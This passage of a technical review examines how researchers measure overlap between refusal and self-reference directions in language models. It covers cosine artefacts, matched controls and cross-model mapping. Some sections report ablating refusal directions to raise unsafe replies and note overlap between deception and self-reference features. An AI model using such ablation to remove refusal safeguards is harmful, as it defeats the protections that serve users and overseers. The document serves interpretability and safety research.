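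A constant first-token vector can survive subtraction if researchers average over all tokens of a prompt. Suppose this vector has a norm of 8,000. It contributes 8,000/20 = 400 to the average over a 20-token prompt and 8,000/25 = 320 to the average over a 25-token prompt, so the difference still contains 80. If both contrasts compare prompts of these lengths, and the remaining parts of the two directions each have norm 20 and are perpendicular to the first-token vector and to each other, the cosine between the directions is 80²/(80² + 20²), or 0.94. Using only the last token avoids this problem. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found massive activations in every token's vector in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, so a last-token direction can still include any variation in those activations.

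Removing common components can also discard useful information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data. Subtracting the average raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered the correlation within each type of group tested, which was the relevant comparison for the study.

### Can the scale of each dimension be arbitrary?

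A coordinate can dominate a cosine if its scale is large enough, and some models leave that scale undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) examined matrix factorisation, a linear method behind many recommender systems, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*. The method gives each user and item a vector and predicts preferences from their dot products. Under one common training objective, doubling a dimension in all the user vectors and halving it in all the item vectors changes neither the predictions nor the training loss, but it does change the cosines between items. In an extreme case with as many dimensions as items, one valid choice of scale makes the vectors of any two different items perpendicular.

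A second objective penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, because the freedom to rescale disappears if every vector is kept at length one while the model learns. Scaling vectors to length one only after training does not help. Bouhsine accepts that the problem is real for deep networks where several training techniques each affect the scale.

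RMS normalisation prevents arbitrary rescaling within the residual stream, so the exact argument applies only to cosines measured after the final normalisation.

A weaker version of this argument still applies to deep models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or greater problems there, because training implicitly determines the scale of each dimension. In the example above, a network might learn a third coordinate of 1 instead of 10 and give it ten times as much weight in later layers. The network could behave in much the same way, but the cosine would be 1/26, or about 0.04, instead of 0.80. The size of a residual-stream cosine may therefore partly reflect the scales that training gave the dimensions.

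### Templates, positions and shared phrases

The chat template can also create overlap. Prompts in the same template end with the same tokens, so their raw activations at those tokens are similar. The shared part cancels if every group uses the template, but it would remain in both directions if only the harmful and self-referential prompts used it.

Token position and punctuation could have a similar effect. Timkey and van Schijndel found that dominant dimensions correlate strongly with absolute position and punctuation. If harmful and self-referential prompts both tend to be longer than their comparison prompts, or to end in a full stop instead of a question mark, their directions could overlap for that reason alone.

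Shared phrases are a particular concern because models use "as an AI" both to refuse requests and to answer questions about themselves. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* shows how wording can enter a direction. For each of 520 harmful requests, the study subtracted the activation after a compliant reply from the activation after a templated refusal. Both activations follow the same request, so the subtraction largely cancels the request's harmfulness but leaves the refusal's standard wording.

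Recording activations before the reply begins may not remove the effect of shared wording. The model uses the last prompt token to predict the first word of its reply, so that token's activation may already make "I" or "As" more likely. Suppose two directions share a phrase component of length 0.8, and their remaining parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to that component. The cosine between the directions is then 0.64/1.64, or 0.39, which equals the largest value reported for refusal and self-reference. None of the studies that measured this overlap isolated the contribution of wording, so the size of that contribution is unknown.

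Researchers could control for the shared disclaimer by using the same opening on both sides of each contrast. For example, they could pair a refusal such as "As an AI, I can't help with that" with "As an AI, I can help with that". Any remaining overlap would be harder to attribute to the disclaimer. If the overlap disappeared, refusal and self-reference might still share a mechanism for producing the phrase, but there would be less reason to think they share one for deciding whether to refuse.

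### Does the refusal direction track grammar?

An unreviewed forum post from 2026 claims more broadly that the refusal direction tracks register (whether a sentence is a command, such as "Write a tutorial", or a descriptive statement) rather than danger. The author extracted a direction from 15 pairs of phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. The test set had 20 groups of four sentences, each with a harmful command, a harmful statement, a neutral command and a neutral statement. One group had a command about making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and a statement about each.

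Register had a much larger effect on the projections than content. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors, was 0.64 for register and 0.08 for content. In 77% of cases, the neutral version projected further towards the supposed refusal end than the harmful version.

This is a useful warning about stock phrases, but it is weak evidence about the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. They compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, so a difference between commands and statements can't easily explain their direction. They also showed that this direction controls refusal, whereas the post describes no such test for its direction. A statement contains no request to refuse, so a real refusal direction might respond less to it.

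The design also favours register, because changing a command into a statement rewrites most of the sentence, while changing the content replaces only a word or two. Averaging activations over all tokens dilutes that small change.

The author tried to address this by extracting another direction from 20 pairs of harmful and neutral commands. Register still explained far more variation than content (0.61 compared with 0.006), which the author takes as a sign that harmfulness may not be linear. The estimator could explain this result instead. The post used the first principal component of the paired differences, and if the software centred them first, it removed the mean difference between harmful and neutral commands. A difference-in-means direction from the same pairs would necessarily give the harmful commands a higher average projection than the neutral ones.

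### Two kinds of refusal with matched controls

The best-controlled example of a large overlap comes from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, the study of 213 matched sets of prompts mentioned earlier. It tests whether models decline unanswerable questions and unsafe requests through the same mechanism. In one set, all four prompts are requests for a phone number. The knowledge prompt is a request for the number of a character in a novel, and its control is for the number of the Library of Congress. The safety prompt is a request for a neighbour's number, and its control is for the number of the building's management office.

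The researchers kept a set only if six models refused both of its refusal prompts and answered both of its controls. The six were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal. They recorded activations at the last prompt token and subtracted each control from its matching refusal prompt. The table gives the results for the three original models and two newer models used as a further check.

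| Model | Raw cosine, two refusals | Raw cosine, two controls | Cosine between difference vectors | Classifier accuracy, safety to knowledge | Classifier accuracy, knowledge to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 85% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 81% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 86% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 84% | 58% |
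| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 84% | 61% |

The controls resemble each other even more than the refusals do, which the researchers take as evidence that shared templates don't explain the overlap. But raw cosines above 0.9 mostly reflect what all the prompts have in common, so this comparison provides little information about the difference vectors. Subtracting matched controls is a better safeguard against template effects.

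A shared edit can still remain after that subtraction. In the example, both refusal prompts ask about a person and both controls ask about an institution, so both directions include "person minus institution". The prompts cover 20 topics, and this swap may not be common. The cosine was still 0.76 in Qwen3.5 on a separate set of 125 examples derived from another benchmark.

The researchers chose the layer where the two directions were most similar, which favours high values somewhat. They then split each direction into a shared part, along the line halfway between the two, and a type-specific remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow directly from the cosine *c*:

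$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

The split therefore provides no new evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would have a "shared part" of 0.71. The two remainders always point in exactly opposite directions, so they form a single axis with knowledge at one end and safety at the other.

A classifier trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls also worked fairly well on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals did little better than guessing on safety refusals. This asymmetry can't be seen in a cosine. Accuracy also depends on each classifier's threshold, so a difference between the two sets of controls might account for part of the gap.

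The study proposes that models "commit then specify", meaning that they first commit to refusing and then determine the reason in the last layers. When the researchers translated the final-layer directions into words, the part shared by the two types of refusal favoured "sorry" and "regret". The axis between the two types separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The two types moved in opposite directions along this axis only near the end of the network. Their signs must be opposite at the final layer because the researchers defined the axis there, but the researchers found a similar late divergence using axes from other layers.

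The behavioural tests are more limited. Adding either direction made the fine-tuned models refuse more of the control prompts. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In one matched example, steering towards the knowledge end produced explanations about uncertainty, while steering towards the safety end produced explanations about safety. The study counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unfortunately", so a direction that only made those phrases more likely would also raise the count.

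The researchers also disabled the attention heads that contributed most to the shared direction, and the activations' projections onto it fell. This drop is partly expected because they selected the heads for that contribution, and they did not measure the refusal rate. The study gives good evidence of a common direction that can influence both kinds of refusal. To show that the model depends on it, researchers would need to ablate the shared part and then measure both refusal rates.

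### Tests for a common mechanism

If a future study found a large cosine between the refusal and self-reference directions, the same ablation would help test whether they share a mechanism. Researchers could remove the component that the two directions share, then measure refusals, self-reports and performance on unrelated tasks.

| Refusals | Self-reports | Unrelated tasks | Likely interpretation |
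|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | Unchanged | Both behaviours depend on the shared component |
| Change | Unchanged | Unchanged | Only refusal depends on it |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The overlap may come from a template, wording or a dominant dimension |
| Change | Change | Get worse | The ablation may have disrupted the model in general |

The outcome in the last row is plausible, because a dominant dimension can be important to the network without having anything to do with refusal. A better control than removing a random direction is removing an unrelated direction along which activations are equally large. The random control is not strict enough, because it would usually remove much less of the activation's length.

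Researchers could also test whether the refusal direction changes self-reports and whether the self-referential direction changes refusals. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses this approach for text and images, comparing the cosine between two steering vectors with how well each works in the other medium. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets out suitable controls. Steering with the direction must favour the target concept over a control concept, steering with the control's own direction must do the reverse, and steering with random directions must do neither. The paper also scales steering strength to the activation's norm so that results from different models are comparable.

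Steering along one of two overlapping directions also moves the activation along the other, so some transfer follows from the geometry alone. Researchers should therefore also steer separately with the parts of the refusal direction that are parallel and perpendicular to the self-reference direction. If the parallel part changes both refusals and self-reports, while the perpendicular part changes only refusals, the parallel part is a good candidate for a common mechanism.

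Matched controls are also needed, because a shared phrase could transfer in the same way. The two contrasts should use different edits. For example, they shouldn't both replace a person with an institution. Repeating the measurement with another template, other prompt lengths and replies without "as an AI" would show whether the overlap depends on any of these.

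## How can the geometry of different models be compared?

Removing a shared component can test for a common mechanism within one model. Some researchers claim that refusal and self-reference are separate in language models generally, and support this with measurements from as many as ten models. Their claim requires a way to compare directions from different networks. Taking the cosine between them usually doesn't work, because a vector from one model has no fixed meaning in another.

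### Why the coordinates do not match

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions and that of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so vectors from the two have no dot product. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 4,096, so software can compute a cosine between their vectors. But each model started training from its own random weights, and nothing made the 17th number in one stream correspond to the 17th in the other.

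Such a cosine can take any value. Suppose *r* = (3, 4, 0) and *s* = (4, −2, 4) from the first example are a model's refusal and self-referential directions, with a cosine of 0.13. An exact copy of the model has the same two vectors, so the cosine between the two refusal directions is 1. Now rotate the copy's residual stream by a quarter turn in the first two dimensions and adjust its weights to compensate. The copy still writes exactly the same text, but its vectors are now

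$$r' = (-4, 3, 0) \qquad s' = (2, 4, 4)$$

The cosine between *r* and *r′* is 0, although the models behave identically, because the rotation does not preserve angles between directions in different models. It does preserve angles within a model, so the cosine between *r′* and *s′* is still 4/30, or 0.13.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared refusal directions between transformers and state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Before any alignment of the models' activation spaces, the cosine between the two directions was 0.01, about what two random directions would give. A cosine near zero between two models is therefore no evidence that they represent refusal differently.

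### Models trained from the same base

Models fine-tuned from the same base model are a partial exception. They start with identical coordinates, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less than the original training did, so a direction is likely to keep roughly the same meaning.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, relied on this to compare three ways of teaching refusal: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the same fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether each request is safe, and ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They applied these methods to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, then extracted a difference-in-means refusal direction at every layer of each model, using the same 256 prompt pairs for every model.

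In all three families, each training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than either was to the one from reasoning-based training. In Gemma, the three directions became more alike in layers 13 to 21. After layer 21, the cosine between the fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72.

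Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the cosine of 0.72. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, cosines between repeated estimates of the same direction stayed above 0.9 in Llama and Gemma. They were only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, so a cosine of 0.72 there could be due to sampling noise alone.

The study concludes that the training method, and not just the data, shapes the refusal direction. However, the data were not fully matched, because the two fine-tuning methods used 20,000 prompts while ORPO, which requires a rejected answer for each prompt, used 11,179. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models also begin their replies to both harmful and harmless prompts with a block of reasoning, so at the end of the prompt they are about to reason instead of refuse. This alone could change a direction recorded there. That explanation fits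 Llama less well, because its reasoning-trained version often refuses direct harmful requests without visible reasoning.

To test how far the shared coordinates can be trusted, one could also compare the two Gemma models' directions for an unrelated concept, such as past versus present tense. If those directions also had a cosine of 0.72, the change in the refusal direction would reflect general drift in the coordinates. Nguyen and colleagues compare only refusal directions, so they can't tell drift from a change in refusal.

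### Alternatives for unrelated models

Models with different bases need another approach. Each of the methods below avoids the problem of unrelated coordinates, but makes assumptions of its own.

| Method | What it requires | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Angles within each model | The same contrast sets, estimator and token position, and comparable layers | Whether two directions have a similar relation in both models |
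| Representational similarity analysis | The same prompts or concepts, and a suitable measure of similarity | Whether both models treat the same items as alike |
| Centred kernel alignment | The same prompts | How similar the activations are overall, mostly in dimensions with high variance |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Paired prompts and a relation close to a rotation | Whether a direction from one model lands on its counterpart in the other |
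| Ridge map | Paired prompts and a linear relation | Whether one model's activations predict the other's |
| Behavioural transfer | A map, and a behaviour that both models have | Whether a mapped direction has the same effect |

### Angles, layers and thresholds

The simplest method is to measure the cosine similarity between the refusal and self-referential directions in each model, then compare the results. This needs a self-referential direction from every model, so the comparison can't include Dadfar's Qwen experiments, which did not extract one.

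Researchers also have to decide which layers correspond. Because models differ in their number of layers, they often match layers by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. The halfway point is layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3 8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B.

Matching layers by relative depth assumes that models develop a concept at the same rate, and the evidence for refusal is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues measured the difference between average harmful and harmless activations, relative to the activations' length. After ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, this difference peaked at similar relative depths in Llama (69% to 84%) and Qwen (61% to 83%). But in Gemma, it was largest in late layers after ORPO. Reasoning-based training in Llama and Qwen produced a gradual rise without a sharp peak.

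*Refusal Geometry in LLMs* (2026), a preprint, reports that refusal geometry peaks in the last 10% of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. These peaks are later than the ones in Llama and Qwen above. The preprint compares subspaces instead of measuring the size of one direction, so the two studies may have located different things. The agreement across three model families supports comparing models by relative depth, but only for the preprint's own measure.

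Measuring the angle at every layer avoids choosing a single match between layers. Another option is to learn the correspondence from data, as in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), where several layers of one model can correspond to several of another.

The part of the layer where researchers record activations also affects the comparison. Bosco and Srinivasan compared refusal with a direction that a role-play prompt adds to a harmful request. The cosine was 0.65 in Llama and 0.74 in Mistral, but −0.30 in two state-space models and −0.49 in RWKV-6, a recurrent model. Much of this apparent difference between architectures was due to the recording site. The Llama and Mistral values came from the residual stream, while the others came from the output of a component before it joins the stream. At the equivalent point in the two transformers,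 the attention output, the cosine was 0.08 in Llama and −0.11 in Mistral.

A fixed threshold creates a similar problem. Some studies call directions separate if their cosine is below 0.2. On the simplest null distribution, which treats directions as random, this value is further from chance in a wider model:

| Width | Example | Standard deviation of a chance cosine | Cosine of 0.2 in standard deviations | Cosine at eight standard deviations |
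|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 8.0 | 0.20 |
| 3,584 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 | 12.0 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 12.8 | 0.125 |

The threshold describes the same amount of overlap at every width, but how far it is from chance overlap depends on a model's effective dimension. If the two models' effective dimensions are 50 and 200, the threshold is 1.4 standard deviations from zero in the first and 2.8 in the second, whatever their widths. It would be fairer to compare each cosine with the same model's cosines for unrelated concepts.

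### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis extends the comparison of angles to many items. A researcher gives both models the same prompts, computes the similarity between every pair of activations within each model, and correlates the two resulting lists of similarities. The models can have different widths and coordinates because the method never directly compares an activation in one model with an activation in the other.

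The items can also be concept directions. Twenty concepts give each model 190 pairwise cosines to compare, but refusal, deception and self-reference alone give only three, and two lists of three numbers can correlate strongly by chance.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, summarises the whole comparison in one number between 0 and 1. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* be two models' activations for the same prompts, after subtracting each model's average. The linear version is

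$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the subscript *F* means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating either model's activations doesn't change the result.

CKA can be high even if the models have nothing in common in how they represent refusal. Suppose each model's activations consist of a topic component with a variance of 10 and a refusal component with a variance of 1. The topic components match perfectly across prompts, while the refusal components are uncorrelated with each other and with topic. Then

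$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

The topic component almost entirely determines the result because the formula squares the variances. CKA is therefore better suited to testing whether two models process a set of prompts similarly overall than whether they share one particular direction.

### Mapping one model onto another

To compare individual directions, researchers can learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. They run both models on the same prompts and put the activations in the columns of two matrices, *X*ₛ for the source model and *X*ₜ for the target. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection *R* that brings the two sets closest together. A ridge map *W* can also stretch, shrink and skew the space, with a penalty *λ* on large weights:

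$$R = UV^\top \ \text{ where } \ U\Sigma V^\top = X_t X_s^\top \qquad\qquad W = X_t X_s^\top\,(X_s X_s^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

In the formula for *R*, *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two rotations and a set of scaling factors.

According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Procrustes assumes equal widths, a linear relation and known correspondences between examples. Bosco and Srinivasan handle unequal widths with a rectangular version, which preserves lengths only within the dimensions it keeps.

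A single rotation can align the activations of different models well. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models that were each trained on one language. One Procrustes rotation raised the success rate for matching activations across models from 0.2% without a map to 88.7%. More flexible maps predicted the target activations with less error but matched fewer of them correctly. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors translated by Procrustes scored 5.6 points lower than the target model's own vectors on a measure of steering success.

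A rotation preserves angles, so using one to map a model's refusal and self-referential directions into another model's space doesn't change the cosine between them. The mapping does show whether each direction lands on its counterpart in the other model.

The prompts used to fit the map limit what it can show. With 500 paired prompts in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the data determine the rotation in at most 500 dimensions and leave it arbitrary in the rest. A map fitted only on harmful and harmless instructions might therefore map the refusal direction accurately but the self-referential direction poorly, which would make the models look more different in self-reference than they are.

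### When random directions also match

A high cosine after mapping can be misleading. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted ridge maps on harmful and harmless prompts and found that even random source directions, once mapped, could have cosines of up to 0.515 with the target model's refusal direction. At width 4,096, that is 33 times the standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated random directions. The usual null distribution does not apply after mapping, because the map itself is biased towards the refusal axis.

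A simplified example shows how. Suppose the map stretches the target's refusal axis five times as much as each of 75 other axes. A source vector with equal components on all 76 axes would have a cosine of 1/√76, or 0.11, with refusal if the map stretched them equally. With the uneven stretching, the cosine is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2 + 75}} = 0.5$$

Bosco and Srinivasan also fitted the map on shuffled pairs, in which the source and target activations came from different prompts. The cosine between the mapped and native refusal directions on held-out data was then 0.17, compared with 0.95 for correct pairs. Without a map it was 0.01. The correct pairing clearly matters, and 0.95 is well above the highest value for random directions, but a mapped cosine of 0.4 would be no evidence of a match.

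Even the 0.95 is partly a result of how the map is fitted. A good map takes each source activation close to the target activation for the same prompt. It therefore also takes the source's harmful and harmless averages close to the target's, so the difference between them lands near the target's refusal direction. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within each group, harmful or harmless. If the cosine stayed high, pairing prompts by group alone would be enough to produce it.

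Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation avoids the problem because it has no freedom to create the target's direction. A rotation is more constrained than a ridge map, but there is always some rotation that takes a given direction to any other. The results also depend heavily on how the data are prepared. With raw activations, the rotated refusal directions from Llama and Mistral had cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 with that of Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. After the researchers standardised every dimension to the same variance, both cosines were about 0.998. However, standardising changes the angles within each model, so the rotation then preserves the cosines between the standardised vectors, not the original ones.

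Their better evidence comes from a harm classifier, which they trained on seven categories of prompts in Llama, rotated into Falcon-Mamba, and tested on an eighth category not used to fit the rotation. Across eight such tests, its scores correlated at 0.99 with those of Falcon-Mamba's own classifier. Both were less accurate on the hardest category (0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that the same kinds of harm are difficult for both models to recognise, but the tests measured recognition of harm, not the decision to refuse.

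### Testing whether a mapped direction still works

A mapped direction shows behavioural transfer if it does in the target model what it did in the source. Bosco and Srinivasan removed refusal directions from Falcon-Mamba and measured how often it gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts. The rate was 10.5% before any removal, 41.5% after they removed the model's own refusal direction, and 44.0% after they removed one mapped from Llama by rotation. It was 9.0% after they removed a random direction as a control.

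The effect was less specific in RWKV-6, where the mapped direction raised the rate of unsafe replies from 3.0% to 54.7%, but the random control also raised it to 32.3%. In one part of Zamba2, which combines attention with a state-space design, the rate rose only from 8.9% to 16.7%, and the researchers don't treat that result as decisive.

Mapped random directions can lean towards refusal, so Bosco and Srinivasan made their random control directions perpendicular to the target model's refusal direction. The control shows that removing an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the effect. But making the directions perpendicular also removes the bias that the map introduces, so the control can't show how much of the mapped direction's effect comes from that bias and how much from the source model.

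*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* reduces this risk by training its maps without refusal data before testing refusal directions. A comparison with self-reference could take the same precaution by fitting the map on general text, then checking that the mapped refusal direction changes refusals and the mapped self-referential direction changes self-reports.

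### Ten models with conflicting angles

The broadest survey of these directions is in a series of preprints by Alieksieienko (2026) on Zenodo, an archive that does not review submissions. The figures here come from the abstracts and file descriptions, which give few details of the prompts and methods.

| Comparison | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, deception and self-reference directions | Ten: seven base, three instruction-tuned | All pairwise cosines below 0.2 in eight models |
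| Self-referential subspace with truth, refusal and misalignment directions | Not specified for this comparison | Maximum absolute cosines of 0.032 to 0.090; random baseline 0.013 |
| Self-reference and deception directions from linear discriminant analysis | Ten | Negative in all ten, with an average of −0.654 |
| Self-referential subspace with factual and refusal subspaces | Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Yi 6B | Grassmann distances of 0.896 to 0.959 |

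The result for eight of ten models is presented as evidence that the three directions are separable, but unrelated directions would often pass the same test. If the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.1, as it would be with an effective dimension of 100, about 95% of unrelated pairs fall between −0.2 and 0.2. All three pairs would fall in that range in about 87% of models, or about 60% with an effective dimension of 50. Three unrelated directions would therefore give roughly eight out of ten, but so would three related directions that were noisy enough.

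The low cosines between the self-referential subspace and the other directions are also hard to assess. The baseline of 0.013 is the average for two random directions at widths of about 3,600 to 4,100. But the values of 0.032 to 0.090 are maximums for a subspace, so the level expected by chance depends on the subspace's size. If the maximum is the cosine between a direction and its projection onto the subspace, random subspaces of about 4 to 33 dimensions in a stream of width 4,096 would give the same range. The abstract doesn't give the size of the subspace or say which value belongs to refusal. Even at 0.090, less than 1% of a direction's squared length would lie in the subspace, so it is reasonable to describe the angle as nearly perpendicular.

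The average of −0.654 is the real puzzle. Alieksieienko describes it as a universal overlap between self-reference and deception, yet in the survey of three directions the same pair had a cosine below 0.2 in at least eight models. There are several possible explanations:

- **The sign.** The abstract says "below 0.2" without specifying absolute values. A cosine of −0.65 is below 0.2, so if the test used signed values, the two results would not conflict at all. The claim of separability would then fail, because strongly opposed directions would count as separate.
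- **The estimator.** The −0.654 comes from linear discriminant analysis, which can turn perpendicular differences in means into strongly opposed directions, as in the earlier worked example. The abstract of the other survey doesn't name its estimator.
- **The number of dimensions.** The file list for the discriminant study describes results for nine models after reduction to 50 principal components. A chance cosine has a standard deviation of 0.14 in 50 dimensions, about nine times the value at width 4,096. Chance alone still wouldn't explain −0.654, which is 4.6 standard deviations from zero.
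- **The prompts.** If one group of prompts was on the positive side of one contrast and the negative side of the other, three equally distinct groups would give a cosine of −0.5. The abstracts don't describe the contrast sets well enough to check this.
- **The models.** Both file lists include GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, though not always clearly in the same version. Mistral and DeepSeek models also appear in both. Different models are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

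The sign and the estimator are the most plausible explanations. The deposited files include raw cosines for each model, so checking them could settle both. A direct test would be to apply both estimators to the same activations.

Agreement in all ten models doesn't rule out a problem with the method. The reported p-value of 0.0010 is the smallest this test can give for ten models, since the chance of ten negative signs is 1 in 1,024. That calculation treats the models as independent, but if all ten received the same prompts and analysis, an artefact of either could make every cosine negative.

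In another deposit, Alieksieienko used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2 9B and found that self-reference and deception shared 32.2 times as many features as expected by chance. The overlap was the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions. This is evidence that self-reference and deception are related in some way, but a count of shared features doesn't determine the angle between their directions, because one contrast could strengthen a feature that the other weakens.

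The Grassmann distances in the table are no easier to interpret. A Grassmann distance summarises the principal angles between two subspaces, but researchers define it in several ways. *Refusal Geometry in LLMs* reports a distance of 0.944 between refusal and hallucination subspaces and describes them as nearly orthogonal. That distance corresponds to about 85° (a cosine of 0.09) if it is an angle expressed as a fraction of 90°, but to about 71° (a cosine of 0.33) if it is the sine of a typical angle. The 0.896 in Alieksieienko's results would likewise correspond to 81° or 64°. Readers can't compare these distances with ordinary cosines, or with the values expected by chance, without knowing the formula and the number of dimensions.

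Alieksieienko used Procrustes alignment to map a direction from Llama to Gemma 2 9B. The mapped direction was nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own (cosine −0.04), and steering with it failed. But steering with Gemma's own direction also failed, so the behavioural test couldn't distinguish a good map from a bad one. Transferring a direction known to steer both models would have shown whether the map was adequate.

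### Can ten models show that training has no effect?

The survey of refusal, deception and self-reference also concludes that the separation comes from pretraining and that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) doesn't affect it. It bases this on a comparison of seven base models with three instruction-tuned ones, which found no significant difference (*t* = 0.79, *p* = 0.45). According to the file list, the test compared the cosine between deception and self-reference, so it isn't direct evidence about refusal.

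The sample is also too small to show that an effect is absent. If *σ* is the standard deviation between models of the same type, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{7}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.69\,\sigma$$

The observed difference is therefore about 0.5*σ*, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0*σ* to 2.1*σ*. An effect of 0.8*σ*, which researchers conventionally call large, would reach significance less than one time in five. An effect would have to be about 2.2*σ* to have an 80% chance of being detected.

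The two groups also contain different model families, so differences between developers could hide or imitate an effect of training. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model removes that problem. *Three Mechanistically Distinct Classes of RLHF Alignment* (Alieksieienko, 2026) makes this comparison for the strength of the self-referential signal. After instruction tuning, the signal was at 11.6% of its base level in Llama 3.1 8B, 10.5% in Mistral 7B, 73% in Gemma 2 2B, and 107% in Gemma 2 9B.

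A weaker signal can still point in the same direction, so these changes don't prove that training alters the angle with refusal or deception. They contradict the broader claim that training leaves self-reference unchanged. Kim and colleagues compared an angle before and after instruction tuning, but in only one matched pair, the two versions of Llama 3 8B. Repeating that measurement in many matched pairs, with the same prompts and estimator, would test the effect of training much more directly than comparing seven base models with three unrelated instruction-tuned ones.
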